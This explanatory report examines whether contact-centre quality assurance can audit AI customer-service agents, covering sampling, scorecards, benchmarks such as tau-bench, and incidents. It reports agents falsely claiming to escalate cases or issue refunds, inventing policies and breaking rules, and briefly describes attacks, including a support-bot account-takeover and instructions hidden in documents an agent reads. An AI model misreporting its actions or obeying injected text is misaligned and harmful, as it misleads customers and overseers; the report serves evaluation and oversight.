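# Whether contact centre quality assurance can audit AI agents at scale

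## How contact centres check conversations, and the case for checking AI agents the same way

A contact centre answers an organisation's customers by phone, chat, email and text message. Its representatives, also called agents, usually handle far more conversations than a supervisor could review. In quality assurance (QA), evaluators therefore score some of the conversations against the company's standards and legal duties. Companies now also use AI agents, which are language-model systems that talk to customers and can act for them through software tools. Vendors sell much the same QA process for checking these systems.

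### One call through the cycle

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, publishes its rules for checking phone calls. Under *Embedded Quality (EQ) Program for Accounts Management, Campus Collection, Campus Examination*, a chapter of the IRS manual (August 2023 edition), callers first hear an announcement that the call may be monitored or recorded. The system then records the whole conversation. For one call in ten, chosen at random, it also records the representative's screen, including up to an hour of research after the caller hangs up.

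An algorithm in the recording system then draws calls at random. On most lines, the evaluators who score them work in a central unit, separate from the sites that took the calls. The IRS does not let evaluators drop a selected call, look for interesting ones, or excuse a call because the representative was a trainee. If the caller asked for the recording to stop, the system substitutes another call. It deletes unreviewed recordings after 60 days and keeps reviewed ones for 18 months.

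The evaluator then scores the call on a form whose items fall under five headings: correct answer and resolution for the customer, compliance with the law, compliance with internal procedure, professionalism, and timeliness. The score under each heading is the number of items done correctly divided by the number that applied. If eight procedural items applied and the representative missed one, the procedural score is 7/8, or 87.5%. Some rules make fine distinctions, such as counting a calculation error of more than $5 against the answer and resolution score but a smaller one only against the procedural score.

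The site can dispute the result by filing a rebuttal. The IRS amendment *Add Wording to IRM 21.10.1.9.6.1(5)* (February 2026) requires managers, where possible, to go back to the recording and check their facts before they object. Commercial software has the same step. In Qualtrics' *Appeals & Rebuttals*, a user files a request from the disputed conversation, and someone with the right permissions decides whether to change the score.

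The IRS keeps coaching separate from its national scores, which it never uses to evaluate individual employees. Managers review their own selection of calls for that purpose. *Employee Work Reviews*, a 2009 IRS guide for managers of collection staff, set a minimum of two complete calls per employee each month. Under the guide, managers were also to check that any action promised on the phone had taken place afterwards. Other IRS rules from the same year let employees listen, during working time, to the calls on which their managers had judged them.

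The last step is reporting. The IRS combines the scores from the random sample into national rates, weighting each sample by the volume of calls it represents. For many measures, it aims for a margin of error of plus or minus 5 percentage points at 90% confidence. In an example from its manual, a site has a goal of 85% and an estimate of 82%, plus or minus 4 points. The true figure probably lies between 78% and 86%, so the site cannot tell whether it met its goal.

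### Sampling, scorecards, calibration and speech analytics

Four practices support this cycle, at the IRS and in commercial centres. One is sampling, which means scoring a small share of conversations to learn about all of them. A statistician can calculate how far off the result may be only if the conversations are chosen at random rather than by a supervisor.

A scorecard is the list of weighted questions that the evaluator answers about each conversation, such as whether the representative confirmed the caller's identity. Many scorecards also list critical errors, which fail the whole conversation regardless of the other scores.

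Evaluators interpret the same question differently, so centres hold calibration sessions in which evaluators score the same conversation and settle their differences. *Call Calibration* (Beres, 2012), a US government guide, advised new teams to aim at first for overall scores within five points of each other and to narrow the gap over later sessions.

Speech analytics software transcribes calls and searches them for words, phrases and acoustic patterns, so a centre can check every call for, say, a threat to sue. According to the vendor Puzzel in CX Today's *Contact Center Industry Reports*, 78% of contact centres analyse conversations with AI or automation, which is a broader category than speech analytics.

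Banks, insurers and debt collectors have a further reason to do all this. The law governs part of what their representatives say to customers, and a firm can be liable for a bad call even if the customer never complains. Sampled scores help the firm estimate how often its staff follow the rules, and calibration makes those estimates easier to defend. Analytics helps it look for calls where they don't. If a regulator asks, the firm can show the stored recordings and scores.

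### Four jobs under one name

The IRS separates several kinds of review that a company can easily group together as QA. Each has a different purpose, and a set of calls that suits one can be wrong for another.

One purpose of checking conversations is to estimate the centre's average performance. The random national sample exists for this, and adding calls because they look suspicious would bias the estimate.

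Finding rare breaches is a different task from estimating average quality. A breach is a conversation that breaks a law, a rule or a company policy, and breaches can occur even when the average is good. If 99.9% of a million conversations are sound, a thousand are not. To find those thousand, reviewers need to focus on suspicious calls, which a sample used to estimate the average must not favour. The IRS's local reviews come closest to this approach. Local staff concentrate on known problem areas, and the IRS warns that the resulting scores may be lower than the national ones and need not be statistically valid.

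Managers also use QA to coach individual employees. This requires several calls by the same person, and scores fair enough to hold up if the employee disputes them. An AI agent cannot be coached in this way, so the equivalent is to change its instructions, its tools or the documents it draws on.

Finally, a company may need evidence that will persuade an outsider, such as a regulator, a court or a legislature, which may doubt the contact centre's good faith. The outsider can listen to a sample of calls itself. TIGTA (2026), the inspector general that oversees the IRS, listened to 200 of the nearly 3.8 million calls (about one in 19,000) that the agency recorded on two groups of phone lines between February and May 2025, and found the service generally courteous. The outsider can instead audit the centre's own quality scores. A 2006 audit, *Data Used to Report Toll-Free Telephone Quality Are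 Reliable*, examined the IRS's database of these scores and found it generally valid and reliable.

### What an AI agent consists of, and how many companies use one

On the phone, an AI agent usually starts by using speech recognition to turn the caller's words into text. A language model processes the text and selects the next step based on written instructions. It can look things up in a knowledge base, a store of company documents such as policies and product terms. It can also call tools, which are pieces of software that fetch or change a customer's records. Speech output then turns the model's reply into speech. A chat agent works the same way without the two speech steps.

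*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at Nubank, a digital bank with more than 100 million users. The instructions set out the agent's role, tone and compliance limits. Engineers turn the procedures written for human staff into "routines" that the model follows step by step. When a customer reports that a card has not arrived, for example, the agent frames the case, retrieves the delivery data, asks questions that depend on the type of address, and offers a new card if the problem is still unresolved. Customer support agents like this typically have 5 to 15 tools. The model alternates between reasoning and calling tools until it finishes the task, fails or needs to ask the customer something, and a working memory holds what it has learned. When its confidence is low, the conversation passes to a human. Nubank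 also logs the inputs, outputs and errors of every tool call. A log of what the agent retrieved, which tools it called and what they returned is called a trace, and human conversations have no close equivalent.

Such agents are now common. For its *State of Service* (2026), Salesforce, which sells these agents, surveyed 3,075 service professionals in 13 countries in March and April 2026. In the survey, 66% of service organisations reported using agentic AI, up from 39% a year earlier. That figure includes organisations whose agents only help staff, but 77% of the companies with AI agents said they used them both internally and with customers. This suggests that at least about half of all the organisations surveyed use agents with customers. Companies with agents also said that AI worked alone in 40% of the cases it helped resolve.

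The number of conversations this amounts to is less clear. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 customers in February and March and found no statistically significant change in their use of company-provided chatbots since 2022. Service leaders are still buying AI, however. In October 2025, 91% of the 321 service leaders Gartner (2026) surveyed said executives were pressing them to implement it. The 199 leaders in a third Gartner (2026) survey reported that by the following spring AI spending had risen by 38%, while total service budgets had grown by 2%.

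### The argument for carrying QA over

A company that deploys an AI agent often already has recordings, scorecards and trained evaluators, so it is natural to use them to check the new system. Vendors encourage this. Microsoft sells a "Quality Evaluation Agent" that scores both human representatives and AI agents against criteria set in advance. Microsoft's *Evaluating AI Agents in Contact Centers* argues for common measures on the grounds that any person or system handling a service conversation has to understand the customer, reason about what to do, and respond well. By this reasoning, the same checks should fit both because the work is the same.

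That is plausible but incomplete. The full claim is that a company can use contact centre QA to audit its AI agents at scale if six premises hold.

1. The conversations reviewed represent the rest. In an example from Microsoft's *Turn Human Feedback into a Reusable Quality Bar for AI Agents* (2026), an agent handles 10,000 conversations in a week and the team reviews 50. Any conclusion about the other 9,950 rests on this premise, and so does any conclusion about next week's.

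2. The scorecard covers what goes wrong. Whenever the agent harms a customer or breaks a rule, some question on the form has to register it. For a scorecard written with human staff in mind, that means either that software goes wrong in ways the old questions already catch, or that someone has added the missing ones.

3. Scores are reproducible. Two evaluators, or the same evaluator on two different days, give the same conversation the same score. Beres described this as the point of calibration: once a team achieves it, "it will not matter who did the monitoring and scoring".

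4. The record under review holds the evidence. An evaluator may have a transcript, the audio, a recording of the screen or a trace, and these differ in what they contain. In Microsoft's *Audio Evaluation for Voice Agents* (2026), for example, the reason for scoring the sound itself is that transcription can alter words or leave details out. The premise is that whatever the evaluator has in hand is enough to tell a sound conversation from a breach.

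5. A judge can stand in for an evaluator. A judge is a language model that scores conversations, and the words "at scale" depend on it, since people cannot read everything that an AI agent writes. At Nubank, Gupta and colleagues require a minimum level of agreement among human raters before they trust a judge's scores on the same criteria.

6. The checker is independent enough. Whoever does the scoring should have no strong reason to pass bad conversations, and a judge should have no built-in tendency to do so. The IRS meets the human half of this by placing its central evaluators outside the operations they review. With AI agents the premise extends to suppliers, because one company may provide both the agent and the means of checking it: the Microsoft package that Mazandarany (2026), in *Introducing Microsoft Contact Center Intelligence*, announced in October includes both. How much independence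 is enough depends on who will rely on the result. A team adjusting its own agent's instructions can manage with less of it than a regulator deciding whether the bank that runs the agent has broken the law.

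## How AI agents fail, and where the evidence lies

If an AI agent says it has issued a refund, the transcript looks the same whether or not it did. A company rule the agent invented can look just like a real one. A reviewer who sees only the conversation will therefore pass some serious failures, however careful the scoring. The table below sorts failures by what a reviewer must see to recognise them.

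| What the reviewer needs | Failures it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The conversation alone | Rudeness, loops, a missing legal disclosure |
| The conversation and the company's true policy | An invented rule, a wrong price |
| The trace and the customer's account | A refund announced but never issued, a change made without consent or an identity check |
| Many conversations together | An error repeated in every similar case, a change in behaviour over time, unequal treatment |
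| Who was really asking, and every text the agent read | Deliberate manipulation |

### What the conversation shows by itself

In early 2026, Olive, the AI agent of the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths, began talking to customers about its mother, which anyone reading a transcript would have noticed. According to the University of Sydney (2026), the company had scripted these remarks and removed them after customer feedback. *Another AI Agent Taken Offline for Lying to a Customer* (Mitchell, 2026) lists a similar case from March, in which the restaurant chain Chipotle's agent answered coding questions.

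Loops are just as easy to see. Brinsa (2026), in *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, retells a New Yorker's complaint about a pharmacy's AI phone system. The caller had to yell at it for more than four minutes to leave a message the pharmacy had asked for. The complaint became public as a comment on New York City's proposed customer service rules.

A missing disclosure, such as a debt collector's failure to identify itself, is harder to spot because the evaluator has to notice what wasn't said. A scorecard question about each required disclosure solves this. Contact centres designed QA to catch failures like these, and their scorecards need few changes to catch them in AI agents.

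A transcript of a phone call, however, leaves out part of the conversation. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026) point out in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* that an error can begin in speech recognition and carry through to the agent's reasoning and tool calls. For each case, their evaluators at the software company Sprinklr read the voice conversation, a text conversation and a reference version showing how the conversation should have gone, side by side. Each case took roughly 24 to 36 minutes, so a full day's work covered only 10 to 15 cases.

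### Invented rules and wrong prices

A wrong answer about policy can be polite, clear and complete. To catch it, the reviewer has to know the real policy.

The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. In 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the reduced fare afterwards. Air Canada had no such policy and refused the refund. Moffatt sued, and the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Moffatt won in February 2024. An evaluator could have caught the error the day it happened by checking the answer against the fare rules, but it came to light because Moffatt relied on the answer and sued.

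In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI code editor, found that it logged them out when they switched devices. Fortune reported that customers who contacted support got an email from "Sam", which described the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy. Sam was an AI agent, and there was no new policy. A user posted about it on Hacker News and Reddit, and customers began to cancel. A Cursor representative then wrote on Reddit that the policy did not exist (aiglobaltech, 2025).

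Cursor's case is harder for a reviewer than Air Canada's, because Air Canada had written fare rules that contradicted its chatbot. Cursor's agent invented a login policy, so the reviewer finds nothing in the knowledge base to compare the answer with and may assume that a page is missing. The reviewer could check which document the agent retrieved before it stated the rule, but that requires the trace.

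The company's own documents can also be wrong. In July 2026 Mitchell described a case at Who Gives A Crap, which sells toilet paper by subscription. The company emailed a customer that the price would rise from $66 for 48 rolls to $69.50 for 24. The 24 was a typo for 48. When the customer questioned the change, the AI agent apologised for the unclear message and confirmed the wrong price. The news site SmartCompany reported the exchange, and the company shut the agent down and sent a correction. An evaluator would have needed the actual price list to catch the mistake, because the agent's reply matched the company's email.

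Olive also quoted wrong prices. The University of Sydney explains that a language model does not know today's prices unless the company connects it to a live database, and that a weak connection can produce old prices. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes how courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for answers that their chatbots invent.

### Promises that the agent did not keep

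Daniel Fisk Bennett, a content creator in Washington State, needed to change the name on his Facebook page to collect his earnings. He dealt with Facebook's AI agent for days without making progress. When he asked whether it was really passing his case to a human, it answered "I'm actually escalating it" and gave him a case number. He later asked whether it had misled him, and the agent replied that it had made up the number and had not created a ticket. The television station KIRO 7 reported the story in April 2026.

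An evaluator who read that conversation only up to the customer's challenge might have given the escalation a fair score, because the agent had recognised his frustration and apparently handed him to a person. Searching the company's ticket system for the number would have shown that no handover had taken place.

The agent's confession is weaker evidence than it looks, because Fisk Bennett had asked a leading question and a language model can agree to a false accusation as fluently as it can invent a case number. A trace would show whether the agent had called the ticketing tool. Meta, which owns Facebook, did not answer KIRO 7's requests for comment. Mitchell thinks the agent could not escalate at all, in which case every promise it made to do so was false.

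Companies can reduce this risk when they build the agent. At Nubank, Gupta and colleagues instruct the agent to confirm an outcome only after a tool has explicitly reported success. They also design tools that the agent can safely call twice, since a model may retry after an unclear result and could otherwise issue two cards. The log of tool calls lets someone check afterwards whether the agent followed these rules.

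### Scoring the database instead of the conversation

Researchers who test customer service agents face the same problem, because a conversation can go well even though the agent never finished the task. The most widely used tests therefore check what happened to the company's records. *τ-bench* (tau-bench; Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) was the first of these. It simulates an online shop and an airline, each with a database, tools for reading or changing it, and a written policy. One language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent cannot see. The agent under test talks to this customer and calls the tools.

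In one task the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or only the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know the savings in both cases. Yao and colleagues wrote each task so that only one final state of the database is correct. To reach it here, the agent must return the bottle and change nothing else. The agent's messages must also contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The database check and the message check each score 1 or 0, and the task score is their product, so an agent that fails either check fails the task.

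The agent can word its messages as it likes and look things up in any order. If it says it has processed a return but hasn't, the database doesn't change and the agent fails. Scoring also requires no human judgment, which is partly why *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a 2026 paper on how consistently agents perform, uses τ-bench. A later version, τ²-bench, added a telecom company. *J-tau* (2026) explains that the customer there also has tools, so the agent has to guide them through fixing their own phone.

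Yao and colleagues also wanted to know whether an agent that succeeds once will succeed again. Their measure, pass^k, is the chance that the agent completes the same task in all of k separate attempts. Suppose it has made n attempts at a task and succeeded in c of them. The estimate is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n:

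pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over all tasks.

An agent that succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts at a task is right 75% of the time. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight attempts, and 15 of those contain only successes, so its pass^4, the chance that four attempts all succeed, is 15/70, or about 21%. Programmers more often use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, which makes sense when they can discard the failures, but a customer who asks for a refund usually gets one attempt.

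In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, and its pass^8, the chance of completing a task on all eight attempts, was about 25%. If every task had carried the same 61% chance of success, pass^8 would have been about 2%. So the agent must have completed some tasks almost every time and failed others repeatedly. For QA, this means that a good score on one kind of request is weak evidence of performance on another.

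An agent can also be inconsistent on tasks within its ability. In Toloka's *TAU manufacturing*, an offshoot of τ-bench, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 60% of tasks at least once in five attempts but only 6% all five times. On more than half of the tasks, it succeeded in some attempts and failed in others.

Single-attempt scores have risen a great deal since 2024. On the shop tasks, AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* (2026) listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first in August 2026, at 91.9%. LLM Reference's *tau-bench* gives 87.1% for Meta's Muse Glimmer in October, averaged over four runs of 110 tasks. Small differences between such scores mean little. Steel.dev, which compiles another ranking, warns that the instructions, tools, simulated customer and number of trials can change the result.

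The tests contain mistakes. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page lists known faults, such as wrong answer keys and contradictory policies, in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. Princeton also publishes a version without them. *J-tau* reports that τ-bench still contains unsolvable tasks after several revisions, and that its way of combining scores makes some models look better than they are.

### The right result by a forbidden route

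A database check can miss policy violations too, as Yao and colleagues acknowledged from the start. If an agent returned Mei Davis's bottle without first asking her to confirm, it would break the policy, but the database would still end up correct and the agent would pass.

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how often this happens. They ran three models on the shop and airline tasks, four times per task, and had a judge read each conversation together with its tool calls and the policy. The judge checked whether the agent's actions followed the policy, whether its statements about the policy were true, whether it had done what it claimed, and whether the facts it gave matched what its tools had returned. Two further checks covered the customer's wishes and questions. They counted a success only if the conversation passed all six checks. The table shows the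 results for the shop.

| Model | Success on one attempt | The same, with no violation | Success on all four attempts | The same, with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 58% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 31% | 4% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 46% | 3% |

Across both settings, between 27% and 78% of the results counted as successes included at least one violation. Mistral's model beat Kimi on the ordinary score but fell behind when violations were taken into account.

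The models also failed in different ways. Mistral's model invented prices, confirmation numbers and flight details. In most of its violations, Kimi misstated or broke policy. GPT-5 often got the customer's consent, said it would act, and then never made the tool call. The test caused a few failures of this kind, because the simulated customer ended the conversation before the agent could act.

Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge, although it was also one of the models they tested. They read all 131 airline conversations that the judge had marked as flawed successes and agreed with it in about 94% to 95% of them. This makes the flagged violations credible, but the check did not measure how many violations the judge missed. The strict scoring also gives a misdescribed refund rule the same weight as an unauthorised cancellation.

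Severity matters even more for a higher figure from *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026). The paper's software extracts rules from an agent's instructions and has a language model check traces against them. Of 58 conversations in which the older model Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned a perfect τ²-bench score, 48 (83%) broke at least one rule. Often the model wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, when the instructions allowed only one at a time. Few customers would be harmed by that. More worryingly, the model sometimes did sums itself instead of using the required calculator, or cancelled a booking without checking that the cancellation had gone through. Seven times in 140 traces, another older model, o4-mini, made account changes without verifying the customer's identity.

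Newer models have the same problem on harder work. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests agents that pursue a case on a patient's behalf. The agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but they broke a rule in 254 of those 921. In 164 runs the agent lacked a permission it needed. The rule that agents broke most often protects the patient's privacy. Claude Opus 5, released in 2026, reached the outcomes most often, in 81.6% of its runs, but broke a rule in 36% of these. Agents broke rules in 11% of their successful runs on the easiest cases and 45% on the hardest.

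Some of these breaches would please the customer. In a test from *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a business complains about an outage. Company policy requires the agent to check that the customer qualifies, open a ticket and offer a 30-day extension. The agent may offer a 50% credit only if the customer declines the extension. An agent that offered the credit straight away would look generous and efficient in a transcript, but the researchers scored the recorded tool calls. They tested three ways of organising the agent, with 30 runs each, and the agent succeeded from start to finish in 22, 12 and 19 runs respectively.

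An agent can also follow a reasonable-looking procedure and reach the wrong result. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) added a second customer to τ-bench tasks, whom the shop's lookup tool could return in place of the person asking. The tool returned one record and gave no sign that another existed. Two recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, then changed the wrong customer's account. When a lookup tool in another test offered a second page of results, both models always fetched it, so the fault lay largely in the tool. Because a trace contains only what the agent received, a reviewer reading it would have seen an agent look up a customer and act on the answer. The reviewer would have had to open the database to find the mistake.

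### Faults that appear across many conversations

Because one system handles every conversation, an AI agent's error can be a shared fault, recurring wherever the same situation arises. In a harmless example, Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote text and called a tool in the same message 449 times, across 128 of 140 traces. They found 29 instances for GPT-4.1 and none for o4-mini. Someone who read only one of the 128 Claude traces would probably have noted a slip, because only the whole set shows that the model regularly worked this way.

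A more serious shared fault may occur only in one rare situation, such as a request for a bereavement fare. The chance that a random sample includes it then depends on how often that situation comes up. If the company tests the agent repeatedly on the same task and the agent fails most attempts, the company has found a shared fault before customers do.

Drift is a change in an agent's behaviour after its model, instructions, tools or knowledge base change. Suppose a company replaces the model behind its agent, and the share of complaints in which the agent offers a goodwill credit rises from 4% to 12%. Each credit may be within the rules, so a reviewer will see the change only by comparing conversations from before and after the replacement, and needs to know when it happened.

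Unequal treatment can also be hard to detect from a single conversation. Cao and colleagues warn that an agent might demand extra identity checks from some groups of customers. Each check could be legitimate on its own, so a reviewer would have to compare the groups. That requires customer information that the transcript may not contain and the company may be reluctant to collect.

### Deliberate attacks

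The customers in the cases so far wanted an honest answer, but the largest incident of 2026 involved hackers. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Meta announced a new AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram in March, and that hackers found they could use it to take over other people's Instagram accounts. By the end of May they controlled well-known ones. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that someone had briefly defaced the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior Space Force official after instructions for the trick spread on Telegram.

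Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, explains that a person who asked the assistant for a password reset could supply an email address. The system sent the reset link to that address without checking that it belonged to the account. Anyone who received the link could set a new password and log in, unless the account's owner had switched on two-factor authentication.

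The breach began on 17 April and Meta discovered it more than six weeks later, on 31 May, according to the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). The filing's official count is 20,225 people affected, though Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) gives a higher figure. Meta's letter describes its count for Nebraska as an upper limit, because some of the people who logged in may have been the rightful account owners.

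Reading conversations might not have stopped this. Press reports describe hackers tricking the chatbot, but Meta maintains in its letter that the AI tool worked as intended and that the fault was in separate code. If Meta is right, an evaluator would have seen a normal request for help from a locked-out user, followed by a normal reply. To spot the breach, the evaluator would have had to compare the email address in the request with the one on the account. Counting the reset links sent to unfamiliar addresses could have revealed the breach without anyone reading a conversation.

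Attackers can also use an agent to target people who are not its users. In *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, Heaton (2026) describes how the security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire spent a few weekends testing customer service chatbots, and companies paid him more than $50,000 for reporting the weaknesses he found. One was in a common feature that emails customers a copy of their chat. De Ceukelaire showed that an outsider could use it to make a company send a fraudulent message to someone else from its own trusted address. The victim never talks to the agent, so their complaint may not lead anyone back to the conversation.

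An attacker can place instructions in the emails, uploaded files and web pages an agent reads, as well as in a caller's messages. The language model receives both the company's instructions and the attacker's as text, and it may follow the attacker's. If the agent fetched the attacker's text with a tool, that text will not appear in the chat, so an evaluator who sees the agent suddenly do something odd has to look in the trace for the reason.

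### Which of these failures are new

Representatives fail in many of the same ways. They misremember policies, and they forget to do what they promised, which is why the IRS told its managers to check that promised actions had taken place. Fraudsters talk them into resetting passwords. A fair comparison would count how often representatives and AI agents make such errors on the same kind of request. Gupta and colleagues compared Nubank's AI agents with its human experts only on customer satisfaction. The agents came within about 1 to 10 points of the experts on four of five services, with a larger gap on debt management. But satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy, because a customer in Moffatt's position may be happy with a wrong answer until the refund claim fails.

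The clearest change with AI agents is how far an error can spread. A representative who misreads the refund rule misleads only the customers they speak to, while an AI agent with the same misunderstanding can mislead everyone who asks. Similarly, a fraudster who has deceived one representative has to start again with the next, but a trick that works on an AI agent may keep working until the company changes the system. However, the company can correct an AI agent's error for everyone at once, instead of retraining its staff.

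Some AI agent failures do not occur with human representatives. An agent may take a line of hidden text on a web page as an order from the company, whereas a representative may believe a forged letter but would not make this mistake. A supplier's update can also change how all the agents behave overnight. When something goes wrong, a manager can ask a representative what happened, and the answer, even if self-serving, draws on a memory of the call. An AI agent's explanation is newly written text, as in the Facebook case, and may be no more reliable than the original promise. The company can instead use the agent's trace, provided that it has kept the trace and given its evaluators access.

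## Sampling: what reviewing a fraction of conversations can show

A few hundred randomly chosen conversations are enough to estimate a contact centre's average performance, but finding a rare breach can take tens of thousands.

### How many conversations centres review

Published estimates of the share of conversations that contact centres review mostly fall between 1% and 5%. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) says that evaluators typically audit less than 5% of interactions. *AI: The New QA Standard* (Hutchison, 2025) gives 1% to 2% for many centres, especially at medium-sized organisations. *AI Quality Monitoring in Contact Centers* (McNair and Webber, 2026) describes 2% to 5% as the traditional range. Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar work for Observe.AI, which makes QA software, Hutchison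 works for another vendor, and McNair and Webber work for the consultancy COPC. Firms that sell automated QA have a reason to favour low estimates, which make the unreviewed share look larger.

Surveys do not establish what share of calls contact centres typically review. In Xima Software's *Contact Center Benchmarking Assessment*, 60% of contact centre leaders reviewed less than 5% of calls, but nearly 20% of respondents to a 2024 MaxContact survey manually evaluated between 21% and 30% of calls each week. Both companies are vendors. ContactBabel is a research firm with a less direct interest in sales. Its *AI-enabled Agent Quality Assessments Optimise Contact Centre Performance* (2021), which was also sponsored by a software company, reports that very few operations listen to even 5% of their recorded calls.

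Managers more often count calls per representative. Practitioners quoted in Call Centre Helper's *Determining the Right Number of Calls Analysed* most often gave 4 to 8 a month, although one team of four evaluators reviewed 50 to 60. The magazine's polls produced conflicting results. Robinson's *Only 4% of Contact Centres do not Monitor Call Quality* (2012) reports that 28% of voters reviewed more than 15 calls per person each month. A year later, Robinson's *Most Contact Centres Monitor Less Than Six Calls Per Agent Every Month* reported that only 14% reviewed more than 10. Voters in both polls were self-selected readers, and the second poll had only 115 of them.

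The same number of reviews can cover very different shares of representatives' calls. A representative who takes 50 calls a day handles about 1,000 a month, so eight monthly reviews cover less than 1% of them. For someone who takes ten long calls a day, eight reviews cover about 4%.

Staffing also limits how many calls a centre can review. COPC's *Contact Center Quality Assurance* (2022) found that outsourced centres typically had one QA employee for every 54 frontline staff. To cover 20 calls a month from each of them, that employee would have to review about 50 every working day. At ten minutes a call, the listening alone would take more than eight hours. About half of the centres in COPC's survey shared the work between a QA team and supervisors.

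### Four ways to choose conversations

Random selection gives every conversation the same chance of review. COPC's quality standard requires an unbiased method, and 63% of the executives COPC surveyed in late 2021 said their centres chose conversations at random. Another 25% said their centres let the evaluator choose, so an evaluator could favour short calls or a colleague's good ones without anyone noticing.

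A company can also sample an AI agent's conversations at random. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), trained assessors compared versions of a customer support system on conversations drawn at random from the same period, regardless of outcome. The researchers mixed the conversations together and hid which version had produced each one. Customer satisfaction scores, by contrast, cover only the customers who choose to answer the survey. In a later four-week period, the company's survey had a response rate of 8.8%.

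A random sample of any size can include only conversations that the centre has kept. In a survey of 207 US managers for ContactBabel's *Quality & Recording* (2026), 28% of the centres that recorded calls recorded only some of them. The figure was 33% in the British edition, *Quality & Call Recording* (2026). Most of these centres chose which calls to record by type, and some did not record outbound calls to US states with stricter consent laws.

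Under per-person selection, a centre reviews a set number of conversations for each representative. COPC's standard requires at least one review per person each month, and at least one each quarter for every type of transaction the person handles. These quotas suit coaching, but they distort the centre's average score unless the centre weights the results by call volume. Without weighting, if the quota is 20 calls for everyone, a representative who takes 500 calls a month counts as much towards the score as one who takes 1,500.

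Targeted selection picks calls that show signs that something went wrong. Software might flag long pauses, raised voices or particular phrases, and evaluators listen to those calls. ContactBabel recommends this because most of the benefit of QA comes from the best and worst calls, and a small random sample is unlikely to contain either. However, evaluators miss any kind of trouble that the software can't recognise.

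Risk-based selection depends on what the centre knows before the call. *6 Contact Center Quality Assurance Best Practices*, a blog post by the outsourcing company 1Point1, recommends concentrating on calls with legal or financial consequences. It also suggests reviewing five to seven calls a week from new staff and two from steady performers. Two-thirds of the executives in COPC's survey said their centres monitored new staff more often than experienced staff.

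Risk-based samples can still produce a fair average if the centre chooses calls at random within each risk group and records what fraction of each group it reviewed. Suppose 10,000 of a centre's 200,000 monthly calls are about closing an account, and evaluators review 2,000 of these and 2,000 of the rest. They find 40 breaches in the closure calls and 2 in the others. Each reviewed closure call stands for 5 calls and each of the others for 95, so the estimate is 40 × 5 + 2 × 95 = 390 breaches, or about 0.2% of all calls. Dividing the 42 breaches found by the 4,000 calls reviewed would give about 1%, roughly five times too high.

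### Estimating a rate

At 95% confidence, the usual formula for a random sample's margin of error is

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the share of reviewed conversations with the feature in question and n is the number reviewed. The margin is widest when p is 50%. With 400 reviews it is then 4.9 percentage points, which is the source of the advice, quoted by Call Centre Helper, that 400 calls give an accuracy of about 5 points either way. To halve the margin, the centre has to review four times as many calls.

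For a given number of reviews, the total number of calls hardly affects the margin of error unless evaluators review a large share of the calls. Another contributor to Call Centre Helper recommends rating at least 8% of inbound calls. At a centre with 2,000 calls a month, that means 160 reviews and a margin of about 7 points. At one with 200,000, it means 16,000 reviews and a margin of about 0.7 points, which is far more precision than most managers need. Settling whether centres review 2% or 5% of calls would therefore reveal little about how accurate their averages are.

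An individual's score is much less certain. If evaluators pass four of a representative's five calls, the 95% interval for that person's true pass rate runs from 28% to 99%. A consultant quoted in Call Centre Helper's *What's the Best Sample Size for Quality Scoring?* nevertheless recommends five or six calls, partly because staff struggle to reach a typical target of 80% with fewer. One failed call in four gives a score of 75%, while one in five gives 80%. The fifth call makes the target easier to reach without making the score much more accurate. Gartner's *A New Way to QA* (2024) concludes that reviewing a set number of calls per representative gives limited insight.

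### An audit of 200 calls

The IRS's inspector general, TIGTA, used a sample of this kind in *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (June 2026). TIGTA divided the calls into two groups and drew 100 recordings from each. One group covered unpaid balances and underreported income, and the other covered general account questions, identity theft and requests for the taxpayer advocate. TIGTA assumed that about 10% of calls would have a fault and aimed for a margin of error of 6 points at 95% confidence. For a 10% fault rate and 100 calls, the formula gives a margin of 5.9 points.

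Faults were much more common. In 52 of the 200 calls (26%), the caller did not receive quality service. TIGTA counted 22 instances of calls that dropped, ended early or never reached the promised transfer, 20 of excessive hold time, 14 of inaccurate information and 7 of discourteous service. Nine calls had more than one fault.

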